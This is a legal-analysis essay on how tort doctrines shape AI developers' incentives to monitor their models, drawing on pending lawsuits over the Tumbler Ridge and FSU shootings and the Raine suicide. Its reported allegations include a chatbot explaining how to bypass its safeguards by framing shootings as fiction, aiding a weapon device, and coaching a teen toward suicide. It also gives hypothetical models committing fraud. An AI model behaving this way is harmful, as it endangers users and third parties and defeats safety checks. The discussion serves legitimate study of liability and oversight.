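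*Machines Without Principals* takes a similar thought further, suggesting that HAL, the murderous spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, may be the agent of no one once it defies its instructions. Lior replies that a human employee has a private life, which is why Gulf did not pay for Gray's dinner, but an AI system is at work from the moment somebody switches it on. If so, nothing it does falls outside its employment. I find this persuasive as policy, because the stranger could do nothing to prevent the fraud and the developer might have caught it, but it abolishes the scope requirement. As a compromise, *Acting with AI* suggests treating deviation from the assigned task as one factor alongside control, authorisation, reliance and foreseeability.

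Open-weight models are a harder case for defenders of vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model without training it to avoid harmful output. Somebody downloads it and asks it a question, and it calls an innocent person a convicted arsonist. The developer no longer controls that copy, so the copy is not its agent, just as a young man who learned a trade from a charity is not the charity's agent in his next job. If vicarious liability were the only rule, a developer could therefore avoid it by publishing the model's parameters, which would also end its ability to monitor the model.

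In one example, a user tells one of a developer's chatbots things that suggest she is suicidal, and the chatbot stores the conversation. A week later she asks a different chatbot from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second chatbot had no warning, so it was arguably not negligent. If she had asked the first one, its answer would have looked careless, and the developer would have been more exposed to liability. Ramakrishnan argues that liability should depend on whether the developer could and should have watched for such signs and acted on them across all its products, not on which chatbot she asked.

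A court could treat all the models on one website as a single agent, but Ramakrishnan considers this strained, and it would still favour a developer that ran two websites. Defenders have a better reply in ordinary agency law, which generally attributes to an employer what its employees learn in the course of their work. The developer would then count as having known of the danger, and the user's family could sue it for its own negligence. This reply answers the case, but it depends on a second rule that again makes stored conversations evidence against the developer.

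### Fixing the model or checking the user

The case most relevant to monitoring involves a model with a dangerous skill, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. The developer can train the model to refuse when it detects signs of bad intent, or it can verify users' identities, partly by hand, and give those who pass a version that answers readily. Ramakrishnan argues that vicarious liability gives the developer some reason to choose the training, even if the identity checks would prevent at least as much misuse.

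Under vicarious liability, the developer pays only if the model's conduct was wrongful. If a criminal fools a model that usually refuses with a convincing story, the model arguably took reasonable care. But if a criminal gets past an identity check, the model will have answered despite obvious warning signs, because its developer was relying on the check.

Some invented figures show how strong the effect could be. Suppose misuse would cause $100m of harm, and both precautions cost the same. Training leaves a 3% chance of misuse, and identity checks leave 2%. If misuse still occurs, a court would find the model's conduct wrongful in 20% of cases after training and in 90% with identity checks. The developer then expects to pay $0.6m in damages with training and $1.8m with identity checks. It therefore chooses training, although identity checks would prevent $1m more of expected harm.

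An obvious objection is that victims can also sue the developer for its own negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the bad incentive remains when the two rules operate together. With these figures, whether it does depends on how often negligence claims succeed. Checking identities would be cheaper if a developer that did so would lose none of the cases in which its model was not at fault, while one that chose the inferior precaution would lose more than half. If negligence claims were hard to win, the developer would still prefer to train the model.

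The problem extends beyond identity checks. Ramakrishnan also imagines a user who persuades a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon by claiming that she wants to defend against one. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person would be, but monitoring her other prompts might have exposed her, and the developer may have been careless not to do so. Vicarious liability doesn't cover that failure, because it gives developers an incentive to monitor for a model's wrongs but not for what a blameless model would miss.

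Another reply is to make the developer pay whenever its model causes harm, whether or not the model behaved badly. Lior sometimes seems to have this in mind, since she writes that the main purpose of the analogy is to apply strict liability. In the example, the developer would then expect to pay $3m if it trained the model and $2m if it checked identities, so it would correctly choose to check identities. But the comparison with employees would no longer be needed, and a court or legislature might as well adopt strict liability openly.

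### When is a model negligent?

If a company is liable only when its model does something wrong, a court needs a way to tell whether it has. This may be simplest for deliberate wrongs. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and worry that rules that depend on intention might let their use go unpunished. Ramakrishnan thinks that a model that hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal has an intention in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. The law firm Jones Walker summarises a similar argument by Gervais and Nay, that courts infer intention from conduct and have long attributed it to companies, which have no minds.

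Carelessness is harder to judge. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, a court could compare it to a professional who invents facts for a client. But if it copied the answer from a faulty database the developer had attached, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on that question, and this objection seems right.

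Ramakrishnan cites scholars, including Diamantis, who would instead judge a model against a statistical benchmark, such as the error rate of competent human doctors making the same diagnosis. This could work well for a self-driving car. But once nearly all competent doctors rely on the same model, its error rate will be the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard. Some tasks also have no natural benchmark. If a general-purpose assistant running a house burns it down, it is unclear whether a court should compare the assistant to a butler, to other assistants, or only to those built on the same kind of model.

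Defenders can answer that juries already judge conduct without statistics. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues more generally that scholars have exaggerated how badly AI fits existing liability rules. Ramakrishnan's alternative also requires a judgment about the model. He would let a victim reach the jury without further proof of the developer's carelessness if the model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. A jury that can recognise such a failure can presumably recognise some cases in which a model "ran a red light". In his scheme, however, the jury would go on to consider what the developer did, so good monitoring could still count in the developer's favour.

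### Gaps in negligence law

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one real advantage over negligence law, which mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage. Negligence law usually offers nothing to a victim who has lost only money, unless the victim had a special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, but could not recover for the accountants' negligence.

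Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a customer to do so. The developer never tested the model for a tendency to commit fraud. Most people would want the customer to have a claim against the developer, but under the orthodox rule the developer is in the same position as the accountants. Ramakrishnan describes similar gaps when a chatbot distresses a child by talking to him sexually, and when a shop's security system wrongly locks a shopper in.

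An employer is liable for fraud an employee commits within the scope of the job, and the same rule would give the defrauded customer a claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence law by giving developers a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He has a good practical reason, since negligence law could also cover a testing firm that missed the model's tendency to commit fraud or a data supplier that caused it, and neither could plausibly be the model's employer. But his duty is also new, and the customer would have to prove that somebody had been careless, whereas under vicarious liability she would have to prove only what the model did.

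### When supervision makes a developer look like an employer

Even if a court accepted the analogy, a developer could argue that it was not the employer. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's explanation that a principal must remain able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. A developer that reads logs, rewrites system prompts and takes models out of service can do all of this, but a developer that does none of it can say it merely supplied a tool. Franchisors face a similar problem because they supervise shops they do not own.

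The worked example, in which $1m of monitoring halves a 4% chance of a $100m harm, shows how large this control effect can be. Suppose victims can trace every harm and prove that the model did wrong, so that the only dispute is whether the developer was its employer. If courts find that it was in 80% of cases against a developer that monitors and in 30% of cases against one that doesn't, the developer expects to spend $2.6m with monitoring and $1.2m without it, so it will not monitor. Monitoring would be cheaper only if courts found a developer that did not monitor to be the employer in more than 65% of cases.

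The developer's incentive to monitor therefore depends largely on what courts count as control. If they look at what the developer actually did, not monitoring the model is a good defence. The Restatement also counts an unused right to control, which weakens that defence considerably. A developer that can suspend any account under its terms of service has that right even if it never reads the logs. If courts found it to be the employer 80% of the time whether or not it monitored, it would expect to spend $3.2m without monitoring and $2.6m with it, so it would monitor.

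But a developer can give up its right to intervene by contract. If it does so and leaves a bank's own staff to review suspicious activity, it has a better argument that the bank is the employer. Lior's test is harder to evade, because it depends on who is most capable of monitoring and guiding the system, not on who agreed to do it. Even so, the developer could build a service that it is unable to monitor.

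## Negligent supervision: liability for failing to watch

A developer that builds a service it cannot monitor may persuade a court that it was not the model's employer. A victim could still sue it for negligent supervision, a claim about the company's own carelessness, and a jury might find it careless to build the service that way. Good supervision is a defence to this claim but not to employer liability. Monitoring may therefore reduce the chance of liability (L) as well as the probability of harm (p). But the victim must prove that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and the best proof is often in the company's own records.

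### A banker and a missing fee

Under Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm its agent does if the principal was careless in selecting, training, retaining or supervising that agent, as Open Casebook summarises it. A claim for poor supervision has four parts:

- The company had a duty to oversee whoever did the harm.
- It knew, or should have known, of the risk.
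- It unreasonably failed to act.
- Proper oversight would have prevented the harm.

In *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023), Judge Cannataro considered such a claim against an investment bank. The case had not reached trial, so the court had to assume the allegations were true. Andrew Caspersen, who arranged deals for the bank, sent a client a false invoice, diverted an $8.1m fee to his own account and lost it on securities. When the bank's back office asked about the fee, he said it wasn't due until a second closing. There was no second closing, but nobody pursued the matter. To replace the money, he used his work email and a genuine report from the bank's files to sell a charity a fake $25m investment.

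New York's highest court let the charity's claim proceed. Caspersen drank 10 to 15 alcoholic drinks a day and traded obsessively at his desk, but the court held that these habits alone did not warn the bank of fraud, because earlier conduct has to resemble the harm. His excuse about the fee did count as a warning, because colleagues who knew the deal should have found it suspicious. Judge Singas, dissenting, feared "limitless liability" for the crimes of rogue employees. She also noted that the lower courts had already dismissed the vicarious liability claim against the bank, so negligent supervision was the charity's way around the limits of employer liability.

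The requirement of similar conduct would give an AI developer some protection. Complaints that a model flatters its users, for example, would probably not put the developer on notice that it might defraud them. But because the same model talks to every user, a dozen bad conversations are evidence of how it will behave in others, and a developer can acquire notice of a widespread danger from a small sample. The bank, by contrast, could not infer from Caspersen's lies that its other bankers were dishonest.

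A model is not an agent in the Restatement's sense, so Section 7.05 does not strictly apply to it. This matters less here than it does for employer liability, because a developer already owes a general duty to take care with what it releases. Ramakrishnan points out that courts decide negligent supervision cases by looking at evidence such as accident rates and the quality of training, without needing to understand an employee's brain. He thinks they can also decide cases about models without understanding the models' inner workings.

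The duty is less certain when the danger comes from the user. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that people generally owe no duty to prevent a third person from doing harm, with exceptions such as having custody of that person or having made the danger worse. A developer whose model helped to plan an attack may well have made the danger worse, but the developer probably hasn't if the attacker only mentioned the plan while asking for help with a cover letter.

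The victim must also show that better oversight would have prevented the harm. This will be hard if Kolt is right that monitoring may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale. But courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a ship's captain decided not to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but an appeals court awarded full damages. A court might treat a developer that ignored an obvious warning similarly.

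### What counts as knowing

The rule's effect on monitoring depends largely on what counts as knowledge. In the earlier worked example, $1m of monitoring halves a 4% chance of a $100m harm, and here we also assume that victims trace every harm. If the developer monitors, its records prove that it knew of the danger in 80% of cases, but juries find its response unreasonable in only 30% of those. It therefore loses 24% of cases and expects to spend $1.48m, including the $1m for monitoring.

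A developer that doesn't monitor makes no response it could defend in court, so we can assume it loses every case in which the court finds the required knowledge. On that assumption, monitoring is cheaper if courts find that knowledge in more than 37% of cases. The percentages in the table are guesses, chosen to show how much the definition of knowledge could matter.

| What counts as knowledge | Cases lost without monitoring | Cost without monitoring | Cheaper for the developer |
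|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | 10% | $0.4m | Not monitoring |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | 15% | $0.6m | Not monitoring |
| Constructive knowledge, with no agreement on what to look for | 25% | $1m | Not monitoring |
| Constructive knowledge, with a clear benchmark | 60% | $2.4m | Monitoring |

The bank in the Caspersen case argued for a rule close to the first row, under which an employer "should know" of a danger only if it actually knew of several similar past acts. That rule would be predictable, but a bank that never asked about its missing fee would be better protected from liability than one that asked and accepted a bad answer. Cannataro rejected the rule, writing that an employer cannot escape liability by "shutting its eyes" to what its employees do, which would make it "doubly negligent".

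New York instead uses constructive knowledge, so the bank is liable if a reasonably prudent employer would have been aware of the danger. In older cases the warning came from outside, such as when tenants repeatedly complained about a violent building superintendent. An AI developer also gets complaints, and it can read press reports and published research. If users had been writing to it about a danger for months, refusing to look at its logs would not help it avoid knowledge of that danger.

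It is harder to say what the developer should have known when the only warning was in the logs, because a court then has to decide what a reasonable developer would have looked for. Choi says a reasonable developer knows the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research. Following industry practice is not a complete defence if the whole industry is too lax. But he notes that in one framework NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and admits there is no consensus on how to measure the risks.

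Since Choi wrote in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have described monitoring systems with similar main steps. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry customs as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that hosts a powerful model and checks none of its traffic would now struggle to argue that this is normal practice. There is much less agreement on details such as how many flags people should read, how long to keep logs and whether to look for patterns across accounts. Many cases will depend on these details, because most large developers will be able to show that they did some monitoring.

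Choi suggests that courts might judge developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor is not negligent for following a respectable minority school of thought. The same approach would make developers' liability more predictable and leave room for different methods. But developers would largely be setting their own standard, and if enough of them thought it unnecessary to look for patterns across accounts, a victim could not hold a developer liable for failing to look.

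The remaining version, willful blindness, treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer that the French company SEB had patented in the United States. It copied a model sold overseas, knowing the fryer would have no US patent markings, and asked a lawyer to look for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it, and that Pentalpha met both conditions.

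A company that never builds a monitoring system will rarely meet either requirement. Its managers may believe that some conversations among millions go badly wrong without believing that a particular danger probably exists. The court also rejected a test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because that test did not require active efforts to avoid knowing, and not building a system is hard to describe as an active effort. The doctrine fits a developer that switches off a classifier because it keeps finding suicidal teenagers, or tells its staff not to write anything down. A contract that stops a developer from reading a bank's data is harder to attack, since confidentiality is a plausible reason for it.

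*Global-Tech* is also a federal patent case, so state courts need not use its willful blindness test in tort suits. They have little reason to use it in an ordinary negligence claim, because constructive knowledge is easier to prove. The test matters more if a statute requires actual knowledge.

### Does volunteering make things worse?

A developer might worry that monitoring voluntarily will create a duty it did not have before, and two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts give some basis for this. Under Section 323, as set out in the Kansas courts' *Cunningham v Braum's Ice Cream*, someone who undertakes to protect another person, even for free, is liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly and either increase the risk or cause the victim to rely on them. Section 324A, quoted in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, extends this to the protection of third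 parties and also covers someone who takes over a duty that another party owed to the victim. California has adopted Section 324A too, according to Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*.

These conditions exclude much AI monitoring. If a reviewer misses a threat, the victim is usually no worse off than without monitoring, so the monitoring has not increased the risk. Most victims of a user's crime have never heard of the developer's safety team, so they did not rely on it. Reliance is more likely when a developer promises to alert parents if a child seems suicidal and the parents stop checking the child's phone. A developer could also take over a school's duty by agreeing to watch for self-harm among its pupils, if the school then stops doing so itself.

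Courts also read undertakings narrowly. In *Beadell v Eros Mgt. Realty LLC* (Judge Cannataro, 2026), a New York hotel had agreed to check on a suicidal guest. The court held that this agreement did not create a duty to call for emergency help immediately, and that the hotel had satisfied any duty it did create. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there would be no alcohol at his party but did nothing to enforce this. The Illinois Supreme Court held that they had undertaken nothing and so owed no duty on that basis. A developer might conclude from the Illinois case that, at least under this doctrine, announcing a monitoring policy and ignoring it is safer than carrying it out badly.

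The doctrine changes little for harms the model helps to cause, since the developer already owes a duty of care. It matters most for dangers the model did nothing to create, such as the attack mentioned in passing. Suppose the $100m harm in the worked example is of this kind, and a developer that does no monitoring owes no damages. If monitoring halves the probability of harm but makes the developer liable in 10% of the remaining cases, it adds $0.2m in expected damages. This discourages monitoring somewhat, but the monitoring itself costs five times as much.

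### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main rule for AI developers, and Choi also favours it. One reason is that a jury can consider a developer's testing, automated flagging and human review together. A developer with a mediocre classifier might make up for it with more reviewers, and could also get credit for checking users' identities, which Ramakrishnan fears vicarious liability would discourage. Choi adds that teams of people manage AI services in real time, so it makes sense for courts to examine what they do after release as well as what they released.

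A jury can also weigh the benefits of a risky capability. Suppose a model can write code that is useful to most customers but dangerous in the hands of a few. Ramakrishnan argues that if the developer had to pay for all misuse, it would have a strong incentive to block the code even for innocent users, who would bear most of the loss. Under negligence, the developer could offer the code, watch for misuse and defend that as a reasonable compromise.

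Another argument concerns a developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing its parameters. If criminals use the published version in a cyberattack, the developer has no logs, so the victims will find it harder to show which model was involved. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish even when publishing is more dangerous. Negligence gives it the same reason, but Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence the developer must also consider that a jury may find the decision to publish careless. The argument assumes that somebody eventually identifies the model, because otherwise the developer pays nothing under either rule.

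Supporters of strict liability reply that negligence leaves some harms uncovered. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan quotes, argues that if a model does something current science could neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model may itself have been careless. He cites a British judge's remark that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a jury could blame a developer for releasing a dangerous model in a form the developer could not monitor. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. Developers facing suits, including OpenAI, say they took reasonable precautions.

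That defence depends on records of the precautions, which victims can also use to prove causation and knowledge. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would still have to prove causation, and he argues that evidence of it would cost a company more than under negligence. Proof of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. But proof that the company knew of the risk would affect only the size of the award, whereas under negligence it can also determine whether the company is liable.

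### When the model's behaviour is the evidence

A victim who has to prove carelessness is at a disadvantage because the developer has most of the documents and few outsiders understand them. Many of the experts who could explain them to a jury either used to work for AI developers, and may still own shares in them, or depend on the companies for access to their models. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour could usually find enough evidence, but that the expense would reduce the settlements they could get and might deter some from suing.

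He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model encourages a child to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

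The proposal adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from certain kinds of accident. One version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which would give developers another reason to avoid control. Ramakrishnan prefers a version that requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence. He suggests several definitions of a malfunction, including conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, a breach of clear public expectations about safety, and behaviour contrary to the developer's own specific intentions. The last definition might encourage developers to keep their published rules for models vague.

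The doctrine could make monitoring much more attractive. Suppose that juries find against a developer in 70% of cases if it did not monitor and in 30% if it did. Suppose also that, under the present rules, all victims can find enough evidence to reach a jury if monitoring records exist, but only 30% can if they don't. In the worked example, the developer then expects to spend $0.84m without monitoring and $1.6m with it. If the doctrine lets every victim reach the jury, the cost without monitoring rises to $2.8m, while the cost with it stays at $1.6m. Monitoring becomes the less expensive choice because it gives the developer evidence to show the jury.

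But the doctrine applies only when the model's own behaviour is plainly bad. In the earlier case of the user who talks a model into helping with a chemical weapon, the model has not obviously malfunctioned. The victims would have to prove in the ordinary way that the developer should have compared her conversations, a practice for which there is no settled standard.

### Hindsight and early dismissal

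Juries may also judge a developer too harshly because they know the outcome. In the earlier negligence example, monitoring stopped being worthwhile for the developer once courts wrongly blamed a careful developer in more than a third of traced cases. A developer can try to counter hindsight bias by showing the jury how many similar flags turned out to be harmless, but if retention periods are short, the records it needs may already have been deleted.

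Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could discourage developers from releasing useful capabilities, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims about misuse early, though not all of them. For example, a user might use information from a model to kill himself after the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might set a high bar for such a claim but should leave some possibility of redress.

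The grounds on which judges dismiss the weaker claims will affect developers' incentives to monitor. A ruling that developers have no duty to monitor for a certain danger protects a company that ignored the danger as much as one that spent millions looking for it. If the judge instead rules that no reasonable jury could find this developer's monitoring careless, only a developer that did some monitoring can benefit.

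## Lawsuits that use a chatbot company's own monitoring as evidence

In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company's software had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack. OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police. It could not argue that its staff had handled the flag sensibly, because the judge has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true. The argument OpenAI made would equally protect a developer that had never looked at the account.

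### The account OpenAI banned

OpenAI confirmed the outline of what happened in a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

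On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users who return had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

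The plaintiffs also claim that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. British Columbia's government, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice. "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that none of this has been proved in court yet. O'Leary's letter confirms the review but does not mention a recommendation.

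The families also allege that the company was motivated by fear of setting a precedent for reporting users. OpenAI gave a different reason, that the account fell below its threshold. The alleged fear would make some financial sense. Once a developer has reported one user for violent talk, it will find it harder to explain why it did not report the next, so a company with many flags has a reason not to start.

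But a concern about precedent could also be innocent. Any threshold for reporting applies to every similar account, so a careful reviewer should consider how many harmless people would be reported to the police. The messages that staff wrote in June 2025 may show which explanation is right. A jury might accept a manager's written judgment that the threat was not credible. The families would have a strong argument for punitive damages, however, if a manager wrote that the threat was credible but that reporting it would commit the company to making many more reports. In either case, the messages would exist only because OpenAI had reviewed the account.

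### A dispute over where to sue, and who may read the chats

Families have sued OpenAI in both Canada and California. The California litigation had grown to 37 claims by September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and British Columbia and the local school district have since joined it. A settlement could still leave the legal questions unanswered, although British Columbia's premier complained in September that OpenAI had withdrawn from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

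OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. If that is right, moving the cases would sharply reduce the damages (D) in the earlier formula. The reviewers' notes could then cost OpenAI less, but a developer would also save less by preventing another attack.

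The motion of 18 November also argues that the law imposed no duty to warn and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. The free speech argument might defeat a claim about what ChatGPT wrote, but it has little to do with a decision not to call the police.

As of 5 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on the motion. Her order of 3 December addressed whether Van Rootselaar's chats should stay sealed, as OpenAI wanted. The company cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered that the documents be released on 8 December, except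 for the chats about weapons and explosives.

A developer that stores conversations has to expect that reporters as well as jurors will read them. Regulators may want its records too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI has asked a court there to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

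The chats may change the nature of the claim. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fiction. In November it reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If ChatGPT helped her prepare, the families can argue that OpenAI made the danger worse, and they may not need to prove that it had a special duty to warn. Without stored chats, they would have struggled to show that a chatbot was involved.

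### Two suits with different evidence of knowledge

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user in California, killed himself in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's "own systems tracked but never stopped". The original complaint, from August 2025, alleged that these systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

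A software score is weaker evidence of knowledge than a reviewer's note, because it does not show that any person at OpenAI knew about the boy. The family can argue constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable company would have had someone review the flags. If courts required proof that a person knew, a developer would lower its legal risk by leaving the flags to software and employing fewer reviewers.

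OpenAI relies on the same conversations for its defence. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it argued that the full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Raine had also written that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could not have made this argument without the logs. But the figure helps both sides, because each referral also shows that the system had detected that something was wrong.

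The third suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

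OpenAI would find the first half of that defence much harder to use over Tumbler Ridge, because its own staff had reviewed the flagged account. It can still argue that the chats did not reveal a plan and that it knew nothing of the second account. OpenAI did not necessarily watch the Florida user less closely, since there may have been less to find. But a lawyer advising a developer would notice that flagging the Tumbler Ridge account weakened a defence that remained available in the Florida case.

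Judges have allowed other claims to proceed without deciding what a chatbot company owes to its users' victims. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother to continue, but Courthouse News reported that the ruling concerned only whether the case had to wait for a similar one in state court. That month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge could order this because OpenAI can lock an account, which a company that had published the model's parameters could not do.

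### A therapist's duty to protect strangers

Mark Stacey, a Tumbler Ridge plaintiff whose wife died at the school, bases his argument on a California case about psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily identify her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar, and to destroy the psychologist's notes and all copies of his letter to the police. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months after he told the psychologist his plan.

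People generally have no duty to prevent a third person's violence, but the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police. The university objected that this would destroy confidentiality, and the court answered that the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

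In both *Tarasoff* and Stacey's case, staff allegedly recognised the danger and a superior overruled them. But the *Tarasoff* court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they knew about the threat and had spoken to Poddar and let him go, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

Stacey has to show that OpenAI had the kind of relationship with Van Rootselaar that his claim requires. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including her. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

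OpenAI could still owe a duty without a licence. In 2018 the same court held that a university had a duty to protect a student whom a classmate stabbed in a chemistry laboratory, partly because students depend on their university and it controls the classroom. ChatGPT's users may also depend on it, some heavily, and OpenAI can read their chats and suspend their accounts. This reasoning helps the Raine family most, because Adam Raine was a ChatGPT user, just as the stabbed student was a member of the university. The children in Tumbler Ridge had no such connection with OpenAI.

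A chatbot company also differs from a therapist, who is trained to judge dangerousness and meets a limited number of patients face to face. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users, and no OpenAI employee will ever think about most of them, so it would be odd to treat the company as the therapist of every user. A narrower rule could start the duty when trained staff read a particular user's chats to decide whether she is dangerous, because they are then doing something close to what the therapist did. That rule would fit the facts of Tumbler Ridge well, but a developer could avoid the duty by never having anyone read the chats.

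The families might lose even if OpenAI is held to a therapist's duty, because that duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A later statute protects psychotherapists unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar never identified a victim or a school, a therapist who heard the same things from her might not have been liable. But OpenAI cannot easily claim the statute's protection while denying that it is a psychotherapist. And if British Columbia's law governs the cases, *Tarasoff* will not bind the court.

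The plaintiffs would also have to prove causation. Tatiana Tarasoff could have gone away or locked her door if warned, but people in Tumbler Ridge could have done little with a warning about an unspecified attack. The claim therefore depends on what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, and on whether that would still have made a difference in February.

### What a developer might conclude

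A developer that studies these suits has at least three options: monitor and act on what it finds, monitor less, or monitor and keep fewer records. To compare the first two, suppose courts impose a duty only on developers that actually know of a danger, an attack would cause $100m of harm, and monitoring costs $1m. Banning dangerous users has only a modest effect because they can open new accounts. Reporting them to the police as well costs another $0.2m.

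| What the developer does | Chance of an attack | Chance of being liable for it | Developer's cost | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 4% | 5% | $0.2m | $4m |
| Monitors and bans, but never reports | 3% | 50% | $2.5m | $4m |
| Monitors, bans and reports | 2% | 10% | $1.4m | $3.2m |

A developer is worst off when its staff recognise a threat but the company does not report it, which is the position the plaintiffs say OpenAI was in. A developer that already monitors would therefore start reporting. But one that has not yet built a monitoring system would do better never to build one, unless it expected to be liable for more than 35% of attacks even without one.

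If courts accept OpenAI's argument that there is no duty to warn, the developer owes nothing in any of the three cases. It spends $1.2m if it monitors and reports, and nothing if it doesn't monitor. That difference is the same under a duty that depends on actual knowledge, so such a duty gives developers a stronger reason to act on a flag without giving them a stronger reason to monitor.

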